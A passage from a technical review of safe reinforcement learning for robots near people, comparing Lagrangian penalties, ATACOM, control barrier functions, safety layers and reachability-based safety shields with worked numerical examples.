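Choosing the size of a penalty involves a lot of guesswork. A Lagrangian method lets the designer choose a limit on expected cost instead, and adjusts the penalty during training. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, and $d$ the limit. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big) \Big].$$

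The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost, in points of reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expression in brackets and adjusts $\lambda$ to decrease it. After each batch of episodes with average cost $\hat J_C$, the multiplier changes by a step of size $\eta$ times the excess:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big).$$

Khan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Objects Manipulation in Safety-Critical Coordinated Tasks*, used a Lagrangian method to train a robot arm to move objects around an obstacle. Each step in contact with the obstacle has a cost of 1, and an episode lasts up to 500 steps. Their settings are an initial $\lambda$ of 1.0, $\eta = 0.05$ and $d = 25$. Suppose the first batch averages 40 contact steps per episode. The update gives

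$$\lambda = 1.0 + 0.05 \times (40 - 25) = 1.75,$$

so each contact step now costs 1.75 points instead of 1. If the average then drops to 30, $\lambda$ still rises, to 2.0, because 30 is above the limit. It starts to fall only when the average goes below 25.

Khan and colleagues report an average cost of 10.96 with the constraint and 13.11 without it. But the unconstrained robot was already well within the limit of 25 contact steps. At a steady cost of 13.11, the update above would take $\lambda$ from 1.0 to 0.41 and then to zero, after which the constraint has no effect. The improvement therefore probably came from the penalty early in training, or from chance. The limit is also very loose by the standards of human safety, since it allows contact during 5% of a full-length episode, and the obstacle in this experiment wasn't a person.

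When $d$ is zero, $\lambda$ can rise but never fall, because costs are never negative. If collisions keep happening, the penalty eventually outweighs the task reward, and the robot may learn to stand still.

Constrained policy optimisation, another common method, applies the limit to each update of the policy. It estimates how a small change would affect reward and cost, then looks for the change that most improves reward while keeping estimated cost within the limit. Those estimates come from a sample of episodes, so the new policy can still exceed the limit.

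### Training around moving people

El-Shamouty, Wu and colleagues (2020) made an early case for this approach in *Towards Safe Human-Robot Collaboration Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which proposes a framework for translating a workplace's task and safety requirements into a learning problem. In simulation, agents learned collision-free point-to-point movements on different robots. Their framework also includes components to explain and verify the learned behaviour, which suggests that they didn't expect training alone to satisfy a safety engineer. Thumm and Althoff cite the work as one of three demonstrations that learned controllers can dodge moving obstacles and reach their goals consistently, but call it irresponsible to use ordinary reinforcement learning around people without safety assurances.

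The way a simulator models people affects what a robot can learn about them. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) describes two earlier approaches. One trained a robot around an avatar animated from camera-based skeleton data, and the other used a co-worker's hand that followed random trajectories. Random movement covers many positions and may make the policy robust, but only from the avatar can the robot learn how people tend to move, at least for the people and tasks in the recordings.

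In both approaches, learning ends before the robot starts work. In the 2026 paper, training resumes when a digital twin (a simulated copy of the workplace) detects a change in the environment. This could keep the policy up to date, but each new version would need to be validated.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed a more complete system in *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*. They trained a six-jointed arm in simulation among random still and moving obstacles, which stand in for machinery, workpieces and workers. They used no model of the human body. A depth camera fills a grid of 5 cm cells, and a neural network compresses the grid into an input for the policy.

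The reward is for following a target pose smoothly. Safety comes from four separate costs, each equal to 1 when the robot breaks the rule:

- The robot's body collides with something.
- The region around the tool comes too close to an obstacle, at times when the tool isn't supposed to touch anything.
- The tool moves faster than 0.5 m/s.
- A joint exceeds 80% of its speed limit.

The training algorithm, P3O, penalises the policy only for the part of each expected cost that exceeds its limit.

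The avoidance policy doesn't control the arm all the time. A conventional controller is more precise, so it does the ordinary positioning, using the policy's output as a starting guess. A second network, the safety critic, estimates the discounted probability of a collision under the conventional controller:

$$V(s) = c(s) + \big(1 - c(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, V(s')\big].$$

Here $c(s)$ is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ is the next state. If a collision is certain in $k$ steps, $V$ equals $\gamma^k$. The avoidance policy takes direct control when $V$ exceeds 0.8.

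That threshold seems high for work around people. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will reach into the arm's path, and the conventional controller would hit them if they did. Even a perfect critic would output at most 0.5, so the avoidance policy would not take over. By the time $V$ passes 0.8, the person has probably started reaching. The avoidance policy may have learned to yield earlier, but it would not have direct control until then.

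Lee and colleagues report that the system outperformed two conventional avoidance methods in dynamic environments, with an average update time of about 6 milliseconds. Processing the camera data, which runs in parallel, took 7.9 milliseconds on average and 72.3 at worst, long enough for a hand moving at 1.6 m/s to travel 12 cm. The obstacles are mostly upright shapes of varying height, which resemble someone standing by the table more than a forearm reaching across it.

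### The price of a collision

The main objection to all these methods is that other rewards can outweigh a finite penalty for hitting someone, so a robot that maximises its score will sometimes do it.

*Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a robot up to 50 points per step for staying close to the person it accompanies, and −200 for coming too close to an obstacle. The paper calls this penalty an "absolute safety override" and argues that its size makes the policy strictly prioritise safety. But the penalty cancels only four steps of the maximum tracking reward. If one violation lets the robot earn that maximum on five more steps, its total reward rises by 50 points.

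More generally, suppose that going ahead instead of waiting gains the robot $G$ points, with a probability $q$ of a collision that costs $p$ points. Going ahead gives the higher expected score whenever

$$q < \frac{G}{p}.$$

If the robot loses 10 points for waiting and 200 for a collision, it should go ahead whenever the probability of a collision is below 5%. Raising the collision penalty to 10,000 lowers this threshold to 0.1%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. A Lagrangian method has the same problem, except that it sets the penalty during training.

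A large enough collision penalty would make the best policy avoid every risky action if each one had at least a 1% chance of causing a collision and the robot always had a safe alternative. But there is no such minimum around people. The chance that someone will reach across the table in the next half-second could be one in a hundred or one in a million. Training also only approximates the best policy, so even a perfectly chosen penalty wouldn't guarantee that each step is safe.

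Rare collisions are also hard to learn from. Thumm and Althoff's training runs have at most 600,000 steps. If a kind of collision has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step, such a run will more likely than not contain none, in which case the size of the penalty makes no difference. The 197 million steps of the dodgeball experiment would contain about 200 such collisions, so a fast simulator helps a lot.

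A learned policy isn't necessarily more dangerous than conventional equipment, which also fails sometimes. Performance level d, the default reliability grade for a protective stop, corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A learned policy could conceivably be that reliable, but showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3 million hours without a collision. That is as much simulation as some 3,300 training runs at the scale of the dodgeball experiment, which would take a lot of compute but is imaginable. The result would apply only to simulated people, though.

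### Adding a separate safety check

The best reply to the objection is to stop relying on the penalty for safety. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) let a learned policy propose movements while a separate safety shield checks them and brakes the arm if necessary. They argue that constrained learning alone cannot provide a provable guarantee, because nothing formally verifies the behaviour it produces.

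The penalty can then make the shield's interventions rarer. Sudden braking is unpleasant for people nearby, and the robot loses time recovering from a full stop. In one simulated human-robot task, the shield intervened in 2.5% of the policy's steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training.

The penalty for these interventions is hard to set. In a benchmark where a simple mobile robot must reach buttons among moving obstacles, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its task performance collapsed.

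Thumm and colleagues also tried a Lagrangian method that accounts for both the size of the cost and how quickly it is changing. It substantially reduced wrong button presses in the benchmark. In the human-robot task, however, even exhaustive tuning did not produce a policy that both performed well and reduced interventions. They attribute this to the complexity of the environment. The policy's limited inputs are another plausible reason. It received only the offset from the robot's hand to the target and the distance to the person's head. These inputs did not include the position of the person's hands, or even which side of the robot the head was on, so the policy had little basis for anticipating a reach, and a Lagrangian method with better inputs might do well.

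Two methods that changed the proposed action before the robot carried it out cut interventions to about 0.25% of steps, with little or no loss of performance. One chose another action at random and checked it, and the other found a nearby position that the robot could safely reach. A penalty may therefore not be the best tool, even for reducing interventions.

Learning can still give the robot better options than braking. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) first train a backup policy to evade moving obstacles, then use it while the robot learns other tasks. Learning alone doesn't guarantee that the backup policy is safe, so its movements would also need checking near people. With a sound check in place, a badly chosen penalty would mostly waste time, so designers could tune it by trial and error.

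## Restricting actions by distance to the body

The second approach builds the distance limit into the robot's actions, so the policy cannot trade a collision for reward. The policy still learns its outputs by trial and error, but a formula converts them into joint velocities that respect the limit at the current moment. The formula applies throughout training and when the robot is in use.

Liu and colleagues control the cup-carrying robot in this way, using a method called ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold"). The first version of ATACOM could only handle constraints that depend on the robot alone, such as joint limits. Liu and colleagues extended it to constraints that also depend on something the robot cannot control, such as a person's forearm.

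### One constraint for each point on the arm

ATACOM splits the state into a controllable part, $q$, which contains the robot's joint angles, and an uncontrollable part, $x$, which contains the person's pose. The robot sets the rate of change of $q$ through its motors, but it can only measure or estimate that of $x$.

The designer picks some points along the arm and writes one constraint for each:

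$$c_i(q,x) = \delta_i - d\big(p_i(q),\, x\big) \le 0 .$$

The joint angles $q$ determine the position $p_i(q)$ of point $i$ on the robot. The learned field ReDSDF gives the distance $d$ from that point to the person, which must be at least $\delta_i$. A point in the middle of a thick link can have a larger $\delta_i$ than a point on a finger. Liu and colleagues use nine points for reaching across a table or into the bookcase. Constraints for joint limits, the floor and collisions between the robot's own parts bring the total to 34.

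The controller also needs to know how each joint affects each distance, which it gets from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_q c_i = -\nabla_{p} d \cdot \nabla_q p_i .$$

The first factor is the gradient of the distance field, and the second describes how the point moves when each joint turns. If turning the shoulder at 1 radian per second moves the elbow straight towards the person at 0.4 m/s, the shoulder's entry in the elbow's constraint is 0.4. Turning the wrist doesn't move the elbow, so the wrist's entry is zero and this constraint doesn't restrict the wrist. The rows for all the constraints form a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian $J_q$.

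### Moving along the constraint manifold

ATACOM turns each inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable $\mu_i$, which measures the room left before the robot breaks the constraint. The original version uses a square:

$$c_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_i^2 = 0 .$$

A square is never negative, so any state that satisfies the equation also satisfies $c_i \le 0$. The constraint manifold is the set of all $(q, x, \mu)$ that satisfy every one of these equations. For a robot that moves along a line and must keep a gap $d$ of at least 0.1 m, the manifold is the parabola $d = 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2$. A point moving along this parabola can reach $d = 0.1$ but can't go below it.

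To stay on the manifold, the robot has to keep the left side of each equation constant. If it controls its joint velocities directly, this means

$$J_q\,\dot q + J_\mu\,\dot\mu + J_x\,\dot x = 0 .$$

The three terms are the effects of the robot's motion, the changing slack and the person's motion. With $n$ joints and $k$ constraints, there are $k$ equations and $n+k$ unknowns, so $n$ directions remain free. They span the tangent space, the directions that keep the state on the manifold to a first approximation. The policy outputs one number per joint, as it would without ATACOM, so any standard learning algorithm can train it.

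The complete command is

$$\begin{bmatrix}\dot q\\ \dot\mu\end{bmatrix} = N u \;-\; J^{\dagger} J_x\,\dot x, \qquad J = [\,J_q \;\; J_\mu\,].$$

The vector $u$ is the policy's output, and the columns of $N$ span the tangent space. To find them, the extended version takes each original action, such as turning the third joint, and removes whatever part of it would change the constraint equations:

$$N = \big(I - J^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{-1}J\big)\,Z .$$

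$Z$ lists the original actions, with zeros for the slack variables.

The second term compensates for the person's velocity. The pseudo-inverse $J^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest combined change in joint velocities and slack that cancels the effect of the person's motion on the constraints. The robot can also add a correction that returns it to the manifold when small errors move it away.

### A hand approaching a robot

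In one dimension, the calculation fits on a few lines. Let the robot's speed towards a hand be $v$ and the hand's speed towards the robot be $w$, so that the gap shrinks at $v + w$. The minimum gap is 0.1 m. With the original slack, $\mu^2 = 2(d - 0.1)$, and the velocity equation becomes

$$v + w + \mu\,\dot\mu = 0 .$$

Putting $J = [1 \;\; \mu]$ into the formula for the command gives

$$v = \frac{\mu^2}{1+\mu^2}\,u \;-\; \frac{1}{1+\mu^2}\,w .$$

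Suppose the policy commands an approach at $u = 1$ m/s while the hand approaches at 0.5 m/s.

| Gap $d$ | $\mu^2$ | Part of the command that remains | Compensation for the hand | Robot's speed towards the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.8 | 0.44 m/s | −0.28 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.2 | 0.17 m/s | −0.42 m/s | −0.25 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0 | 0 m/s | −0.50 m/s | −0.50 m/s |

The robot slows as the hand approaches, stops when the gap is 0.35 m, then backs away. At 0.2 m, the gap is still closing at 0.25 m/s. At 0.1 m, the robot retreats exactly as fast as the hand advances, whatever the policy outputs.

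The compensation also makes the robot follow a hand that moves away, which is less desirable. For example, if the hand withdraws at 0.5 m/s when the gap is 0.1 m, the robot follows at 0.5 m/s. Liu's later theory paper on ATACOM fixes this by compensating only for motion that brings a constraint closer to its limit.

The same paper measures how much the velocity term matters. In a two-dimensional simulation, a robot had to reach a target among moving obstacles, using a simple hand-written policy instead of a learned one. The table gives the share of 1,000 episodes in which the robot reached the target in time without a collision, with ten obstacles circling at different speeds.

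| Top speed of the obstacles, relative to the robot's | Exact velocity known | Velocity estimated from positions | Velocity ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Ignoring the obstacles' velocity is clearly a bad idea, even when they are slow. The middle column is more relevant to people, because a robot usually has to estimate a hand's velocity from successive positions, which magnifies measurement errors. If each position has an independent error of 3 cm, subtracting successive readings at 30 Hz gives a velocity error of about $0.03 \times \sqrt{2} \times 30 \approx 1.3$ m/s, more than twice the speed of the hand in the example above. A good motion-capture system might have a position error of 1 mm, which reduces the velocity error to 0.04 m/s. Smoothing the readings also reduces the error but adds a delay.

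### Changing the slack function

Liu and colleagues found two problems with the original version. The first is that two values of the slack, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, describe the same gap, so the original procedure for computing the tangent directions could give opposite directions for the same physical situation. The same policy output might then move the robot left in one episode and right in another. The policy does not observe the slack, so it could not distinguish these cases, and training failed.

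The new formula for $N$ addresses the other problem, numerical stability, by keeping the directions consistent from one moment to the next. In the one-dimensional example, it would remove the left-right confusion even with the old slack, because the robot's share of the command depends only on $\mu^2$.

In the example, the squared slack also slows the robot from the commanded 1 m/s to 0.79 m/s even when the hand is stationary and 2 m away. The amount of slowing depends on the unit of length. If the designer measures everything in centimetres, $\mu^2$ at a gap of 50 cm becomes 80 instead of 0.8, and the robot approaches the moving hand at 0.98 m/s instead of 0.17 m/s.

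An exponential slack, $c + \exp(\beta\mu) = 0$, gives each gap a single slack value, but it still distorts actions when the robot is far from the limit. Liu and colleagues therefore introduce a third function, which they call SoftCorner and print as

$$c + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 - \exp(\beta\mu)\big) = 0, \qquad \beta > 0 .$$

The plus sign in the equation appears to be wrong. The logarithm is defined only when $\mu$ is negative, and its value is then also negative, so the equation makes $c$ positive and no safe state has a slack value. With $\beta = 10$ and $\mu = -0.1$, for example, $c = +0.046$, which puts the robot 4.6 cm inside the forbidden margin. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives $c = -0.046$, as intended.

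The corrected equation also matches the later theory paper, where Liu defines the slack as the remaining margin, $\mu = -c$, and gives it its own dynamics. One of the two options for these dynamics multiplies the slack's rate of change by $\exp(\beta\mu) - 1$, the same factor produced by differentiating the corrected SoftCorner equation. The misprint therefore seems to be only in the text.

All three versions give the same expression for the robot's speed in one dimension,

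$$v = \frac{A^2 u - w}{1 + A^2},$$

and differ only in $A$. With $m = d - 0.1$ as the remaining margin, $A$ is $\sqrt{2m}$ for the squared slack, $\beta m$ for the exponential and $e^{\beta m} - 1$ for SoftCorner. The next table uses the same hand and command as before, with $\beta = 10$ chosen for illustration.

| Gap | Squared slack | Exponential slack | SoftCorner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.46 m/s | 0.98 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
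| 0.5 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.91 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.2 m | −0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.62 m/s |
| 0.1 m | −0.50 m/s | −0.50 m/s | −0.50 m/s |

SoftCorner interferes least with the task but starts slowing the robot much later. This trade-off matters once the hand moves faster than the robot can.

### A hand that is faster than the robot

Thumm and colleagues give 1.6 m/s as an example of a maximum speed for a body part. If a hand approaches at that speed while the policy commands the robot to approach at 1 m/s, the formula requires the robot to retreat at 1.6 m/s when the gap is at its minimum. A robot that can retreat at no more than 1 m/s can't do this.

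With the squared slack, the robot reaches its top retreating speed when the gap is 25 cm. From then on, the hand closes the gap at 0.6 m/s. It breaks the 10 cm margin after 0.25 seconds and touches the robot after 0.42 seconds, having travelled 67 cm in that time. A shorter reach would end before contact, but the constraint contains no information about where a reach will end. With SoftCorner and $\beta = 10$, the robot reaches top speed only when the gap is about 14 cm, and contact follows 0.24 seconds later.

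The example favors the robot by assuming that the arm can reverse instantly and has unlimited room to back away. A larger margin adds time before contact. If a hand travels 60 cm at 1.6 m/s, it gains 22.5 cm on a robot that retreats at full speed throughout, so a 25 cm margin would prevent contact in this case. But the designer would have to justify the 60 cm and the 1.6 m/s, and ATACOM provides no way to specify either.

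A stationary hand is also a problem because ATACOM's compensation term uses the hand's current velocity, which is zero until the person starts to move. ATACOM therefore treats a hand about to grab an orange the same as one resting on the table.

### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions are an older and more widely used way to restrict actions by distance. The designer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is zero or more in safe states, such as $h = d - 0.1$. The controller then limits how fast $h$ may fall:

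$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The function $h$ counts as a control barrier function only if every state in the region of interest has some permitted action that meets this condition. Far from the person, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, it may not fall at all.

In the one-dimensional example, setting $\alpha(h) = 5h$ gives

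$$v \le 5\,(d - 0.1) - w .$$

When the hand approaches at 0.5 m/s, the limit is 1.5 m/s at a gap of 0.5 m, so a command of 1 m/s goes through unchanged. The controller starts to slow the robot at 0.4 m, stops it at 0.2 m, and at 0.1 m makes it retreat at 0.5 m/s. Two of the body models described earlier, the single sphere around a hand and the seven capsules on a skeleton, supply distances to controllers like this one.

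The usual controller finds the action closest to the policy's choice that meets all the conditions. It does this by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear conditions. The controller therefore acts as a filter, changing only actions that break a condition. ATACOM instead reshapes the whole range of actions, so it usually changes even acceptable commands slightly.

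Liu shows that if $h$ is the slack variable, the barrier condition has almost the same form as ATACOM's velocity equation, but with an inequality instead of an equality. Because ATACOM solves an equality, it needs only matrix operations, while a quadratic program usually needs an iterative solver. ATACOM is also easier to differentiate, which helps when training has to pass gradients through the controller. However, it saved only about 7 minutes in a 5-hour training run.

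In a simulated quadrotor task, ATACOM was also safer than a barrier-function controller and coped better with disturbances. Liu attributes this to ATACOM adjusting actions as the robot approaches the boundary, whereas the quadratic program changes them only after a violation. This must mean a violation of the barrier condition, which in the example above takes effect 30 cm before the minimum gap. A gentler choice of $\alpha$ would make the condition take effect even earlier, so the result may be due more to the settings than to the methods.

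### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed a filter that doesn't require the designer to know how actions affect the constraints. A neural network learns this from recorded data, one step ahead:

$$c_i(s') \approx c_i(s) + g_i(s)^{\top} a .$$

The next state is $s'$, and $g_i(s)$ is the network's estimate of how strongly each part of the action $a$ changes constraint $i$. The safety layer then makes the smallest change to the policy's action $a_\pi$ that keeps the prediction within the limit $C_i$. If only one constraint matters at a time, the answer is a short formula:

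$$a = a_\pi - \lambda g_i, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{g_i^{\top}a_\pi + c_i(s) - C_i}{g_i^{\top}g_i}\right).$$

Suppose the robot is 0.12 m from a stationary hand, the minimum distance is 0.1 m, and the policy commands 1 m/s towards the hand. In one step at 30 Hz, the robot would move 3.3 cm, but only 2 cm are available. The formula reduces the speed to 0.6 m/s, which uses exactly 2 cm. A barrier function with $\alpha(h) = 30h$ would give the same speed. The safety layer thus behaves like a very permissive barrier function, since it does not change the action until the robot is one step from the limit.

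The model has no term for a moving obstacle, which is the more serious difference for work near people. If the robot's action is zero, the model predicts that the constraint won't change. In the example, a hand approaching at 0.5 m/s covers another 1.7 cm during the step, so the gap ends at 8.3 cm, below the limit. ATACOM and a properly written barrier function both include the hand's velocity.

Dalal and colleagues designed the layer for other settings, such as a data centre's cooling system. They tested it in simulations where an object had to stay inside a bounded region, and it allowed no violations during training. Liu and colleagues later used the layer as a baseline and gave it their own constraint functions, because learning the constraints proved very difficult. The layer performed far worse around a moving robot than around a table or a bookcase. Liu and colleagues attribute this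 to the layer correcting actions late, so that the designer has to choose a larger margin in a dynamic task.

The assumption that only one constraint matters at a time also fits a person poorly, because a robot reaching between someone's hands may be at the limit for both. Dalal and colleagues point out that software can instead check every pair of constraints, which would mean 561 pairs for the 34 constraints of the table task. Software could also treat the smallest distance as a single constraint, but the gradient would then jump whenever a different body part became the nearest.

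### What "local" safety means

Liu and colleagues say that ATACOM respects the constraints "locally", meaning at one instant. If the robot satisfies every constraint now, its measurements of the person's pose and velocity are correct, and its motors can carry out the command the formula gives, then that command will not take the robot across a constraint boundary at that instant.

The theory paper extends this from an instant to all later times. Liu proves that a robot that starts on the constraint manifold stays on it, and that a robot close enough to the manifold approaches it. The proof also covers a policy that picks its actions at random, as long as each action lasts for some minimum time. But it assumes that a suitable command within the motors' limits exists throughout the region. That assumption fails when a hand moves faster than the robot, so the theorem does not apply to the earlier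 example.

The theory assumes continuous time, but a real controller holds each command until the next update. This matters most when $\beta$ is large. With SoftCorner and $\beta = 100$, a robot 14 cm from the hand still approaches at nearly 1 m/s. With the hand also approaching at 0.5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5 cm in one step at 30 Hz, to 9 cm, which is inside the margin. Liu recommends a higher control frequency for such steep slack functions. In simulated air hockey at 50 Hz, with an accurate model of the robot, 0.1% of episodes still included a violation, which Liu attributes mainly to the control frequency and errors in following the commands.

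Liu shows that if measurement and tracking errors have a known bound, the correction term also limits how far the constraint can be violated, to roughly the largest error in speed divided by the strength of the correction. For a distance constraint, an error of up to 0.2 m/s and a correction strength of 10 per second give a violation of at most about 2 cm, which a designer can add to the margin. This result again depends on the robot having a command that works.

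Limits on acceleration require a different constraint. If the motors control acceleration, a command has no immediate effect on velocity, so a rule about distance alone gives the controller nothing to adjust. Liu borrows a solution from barrier functions and limits speed according to the gap. For a stationary hand, a simple version is

$$v \le \zeta\,(d - 0.1).$$

A robot that follows this limit exactly has to brake at $\zeta v$. With $\zeta = 5$ per second, it may still travel at 1 m/s when the gap is 0.3 m, but it must then brake at 5 m/s². If it can brake at only 2 m/s², the designer has to reduce $\zeta$ to 2, and the robot must start slowing at 0.6 m. A real arm's available braking changes with its pose and load. Liu says that constructing constraints that account for motor limits is an open problem.

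Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a robot is at the minimum distance from both a hand in front of it and a bookcase behind it, and the hand approaches at 0.5 m/s. The hand's constraint requires the robot to retreat at 0.5 m/s, but the bookcase's constraint forbids any retreat. A quadratic program then has no solution, so the designer has to supply a fallback, such as stopping. ATACOM returns the compromise with the smallest squared error, which is a retreat at 0.25 m/s. The robot then gets closer to the hand and the bookcase at the same rate. This treats the two collisions as equally bad, although most people would rather the robot hit the bookcase than the hand.

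More generally, the theory requires the robot to have at least as many independent controls as constraints at their limits at the same time. A seven-jointed arm can satisfy up to seven at once, provided that they don't oppose each other. When a person leans over a table, several points on the arm can easily reach their distance limits together, while the table and the joint limits restrict how the arm can move away. Such conflicts may explain some of the roughly nine collisions in the cup robot's training, although Liu and colleagues don't trace the causes.

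Local safety does not help the robot find a way around an obstacle. In the table and bookcase tasks, ATACOM kept the arm safe, but a simple controller that pulled it straight towards its target still got stuck. Learning helps because a policy can discover a longer route around the obstacle.

### Learning constraints that look further ahead

A constraint that anticipates trouble would remove some of these problems. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) keep ATACOM's machinery but replace the hand-written constraint with a learned one. Their method, D-ATACOM, estimates how much the robot will violate the original constraint $k$ in the future if it continues with its current policy:

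$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \max\big(k(s_t),\,0\big)\right].$$

Suppose the robot is safe now, but starting ten steps from now a hand will be 2 cm inside the margin for five steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $V$ is already about 0.09, although the ordinary distance constraint is not yet violated. $V$ can also be high while the hand is still at rest, if people in the simulator often start reaching from that pose.

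An average can be low even when rare, serious violations occur, so D-ATACOM also learns how uncertain the estimate is. It limits the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the average over the worst 10% is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. For example, a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 give about 0.038.

In the most relevant test, the learning robot had to drive to a target while avoiding another robot with a moving arm. It could observe the position of the other robot's hand but not its joint angles, much like a robot that tracks a person's wrist but not the elbow. D-ATACOM beat the competing methods on both safety and task performance, and it was the only one that learned to avoid the other robot actively. Günster and colleagues credit its use of the constraint's gradient and the obstacle's velocity.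 Earlier ATACOM already used both, so the test does not isolate the benefit of looking ahead.

Learning the constraint also loses some of the original method's advantages. The network's estimate is always slightly above zero, so a limit of zero would rule out every action. D-ATACOM adjusts the limit during training to keep violations near a chosen budget, which means it again tolerates some average cost, as ATACOM was meant to avoid doing. The robot also has to visit unsafe states to learn which states are unsafe, and a separate memory stores these violations so that they remain available in later training. Günster and colleagues acknowledge that this makes training on a real robot difficult. They suggest combining the learned constraint with known ones but leave open how to resolve conflicts between the two.

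A sensible combination near people might use the learned constraint to start moving away early and the distance constraint as a backstop.

### Humanoids and fast-moving objects

*CBF-RL* (2025) combines barrier functions with reinforcement learning more closely by applying the barrier function during training, both to filter the policy's actions and to reward safe ones. In one task, a walking humanoid robot had to avoid an obstacle directly in the path set by its velocity command. The barrier was the distance to the nearest obstacle, a cylinder, minus the radii of the robot and the cylinder. The trained policy depended less on a filter because it had learned to choose safe actions from noisy observations.

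This is a practical advantage, but if an engineer removes the filter, the robot again relies only on learned caution. A cylinder is also a crude model of a person, since it would need a radius of around 80 cm to enclose someone with an arm stretched out to the side.

Distance constraints also handle thrown objects poorly. The balls that Kohlbrenner and colleagues throw at their simulated humanoid start 2 to 3 m away and travel at 4 to 6 m/s. A ball thrown from 2.5 m at 5 m/s arrives in half a second. To keep its distance by backing away, the robot would have to move at 5 m/s. Moving 40 cm sideways in that half second would probably be enough to dodge, and requires an average speed of only 0.8 m/s. But the gradient of the distance points straight away from the ball, so a controller that follows it moves the robot backward instead of sideways.

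A barrier function can avoid this if it depends on the direction of relative motion as well as distance. One such design, the collision cone, restricts relative velocities that would lead to an impact, so sideways motion can satisfy it. *DODGER* (2026), which cites this design among earlier work, uses safety-guided reinforcement learning to steer robots among moving obstacles. It reports success with a real humanoid. *PAC-MAN* (2026) combines barrier functions and reinforcement learning to protect a humanoid's whole body in dodgeball.

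A ball in flight is easier to avoid than a person in one respect, because it can't change course on its own. A collision cone assumes that the obstacle will keep roughly its current velocity for the next moment. But a hand can stop, turn or speed up within a few control steps, so a sidestep that was safe when the robot chose it can end in the hand's new path.

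## Checking each motion against everything the person could do

In the third approach, a safety shield checks before each small movement that the robot can still stop without entering the person's reachable occupancy, which is all the space the person's body could occupy. This check doesn't require predicting which way the hand will turn. The shield is a conventional program between the policy and the motors, and it applies the same check whether the policy's chosen action is sensible or random.

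Thumm and Althoff designed this shield for their six-jointed arm. They took its core, a planner that always keeps a backup plan for stopping, from Beckert, Pereira and Althoff's *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory* (2017).

### One action, fifty checks

The policy chooses a new action every 200 milliseconds, which is often enough for decisions such as going around someone. The shield runs every 4 milliseconds, so it makes 50 checks per action:

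1. The policy outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each joint. This sets a target angle up to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) to either side of the joint's current position.
2. A planner calculates a smooth trajectory to the targets, using gentle limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
3. The shield takes the next 4 milliseconds of this trajectory and attaches a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a full stop as hard as the manufacturer allows.
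4. It encloses the space that each robot link sweeps through during the step and the braking in capsules. It does the same for the space that each body part could occupy in that time.
5. It tests each robot capsule against each human capsule.
6. If no pair intersects, the robot carries out the 4-millisecond step and keeps the new failsafe trajectory in reserve. If any pair intersects, the robot drops the step and runs the last failsafe trajectory that passed.

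While the arm brakes, the shield tests another step towards the target every 4 milliseconds, and the arm resumes as soon as one passes. A slower arm needs less time to stop, so a test can pass well before the arm is at rest. If someone reaches in only briefly, the arm may slow down without stopping.

The failsafe trajectory follows the same path as the intended one, so the shield can slow the arm but can't steer it around a person. The policy has to do the steering.

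### The induction proof

A distance rule can leave a robot in a state that is safe now but offers no safe next action. The shield avoids this by keeping one verified way to stop until it has another. Thumm and Althoff prove by induction that at every step $t_k$, the robot has a braking motion that starts at $t_k$, ends at rest, and avoids every position the person could reach in the meantime.

**Start.** The robot is at rest at $t_0$. Staying still is already a safe way to stop.

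**Next step.** Suppose the claim holds at $t_k$. The shield tests one step of intended motion followed by a new braking motion from $t_{k+1}$.

- If the test passes, the robot takes the step without touching anyone, and the new braking motion makes the claim true at $t_{k+1}$.
- If the test fails, the robot follows the old braking motion for 4 milliseconds. The rest of that motion is also a verified way to stop, so the claim is again true at $t_{k+1}$.

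The old test is still valid after the person moves because it covered every permitted movement, including the one the person made. The shield needs time to compute, so it plans each step and its braking motion during the previous step.

The starting condition is easy to meet when the arm starts from rest. It is harder to meet when the shield takes over a moving arm from another controller, because the shield then has no verified braking motion to fall back on. The proof also covers only people the system has detected. If someone steps out from behind a shelf next to a moving arm, the earlier checks will not have included them.

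A brief loss of tracking should be much less dangerous than a wrong position reported with high confidence, provided that the system notices the loss. Without a new measurement, no new step can pass the check, so the arm brakes along a trajectory that already allowed for everything the person might do after the last good measurement.

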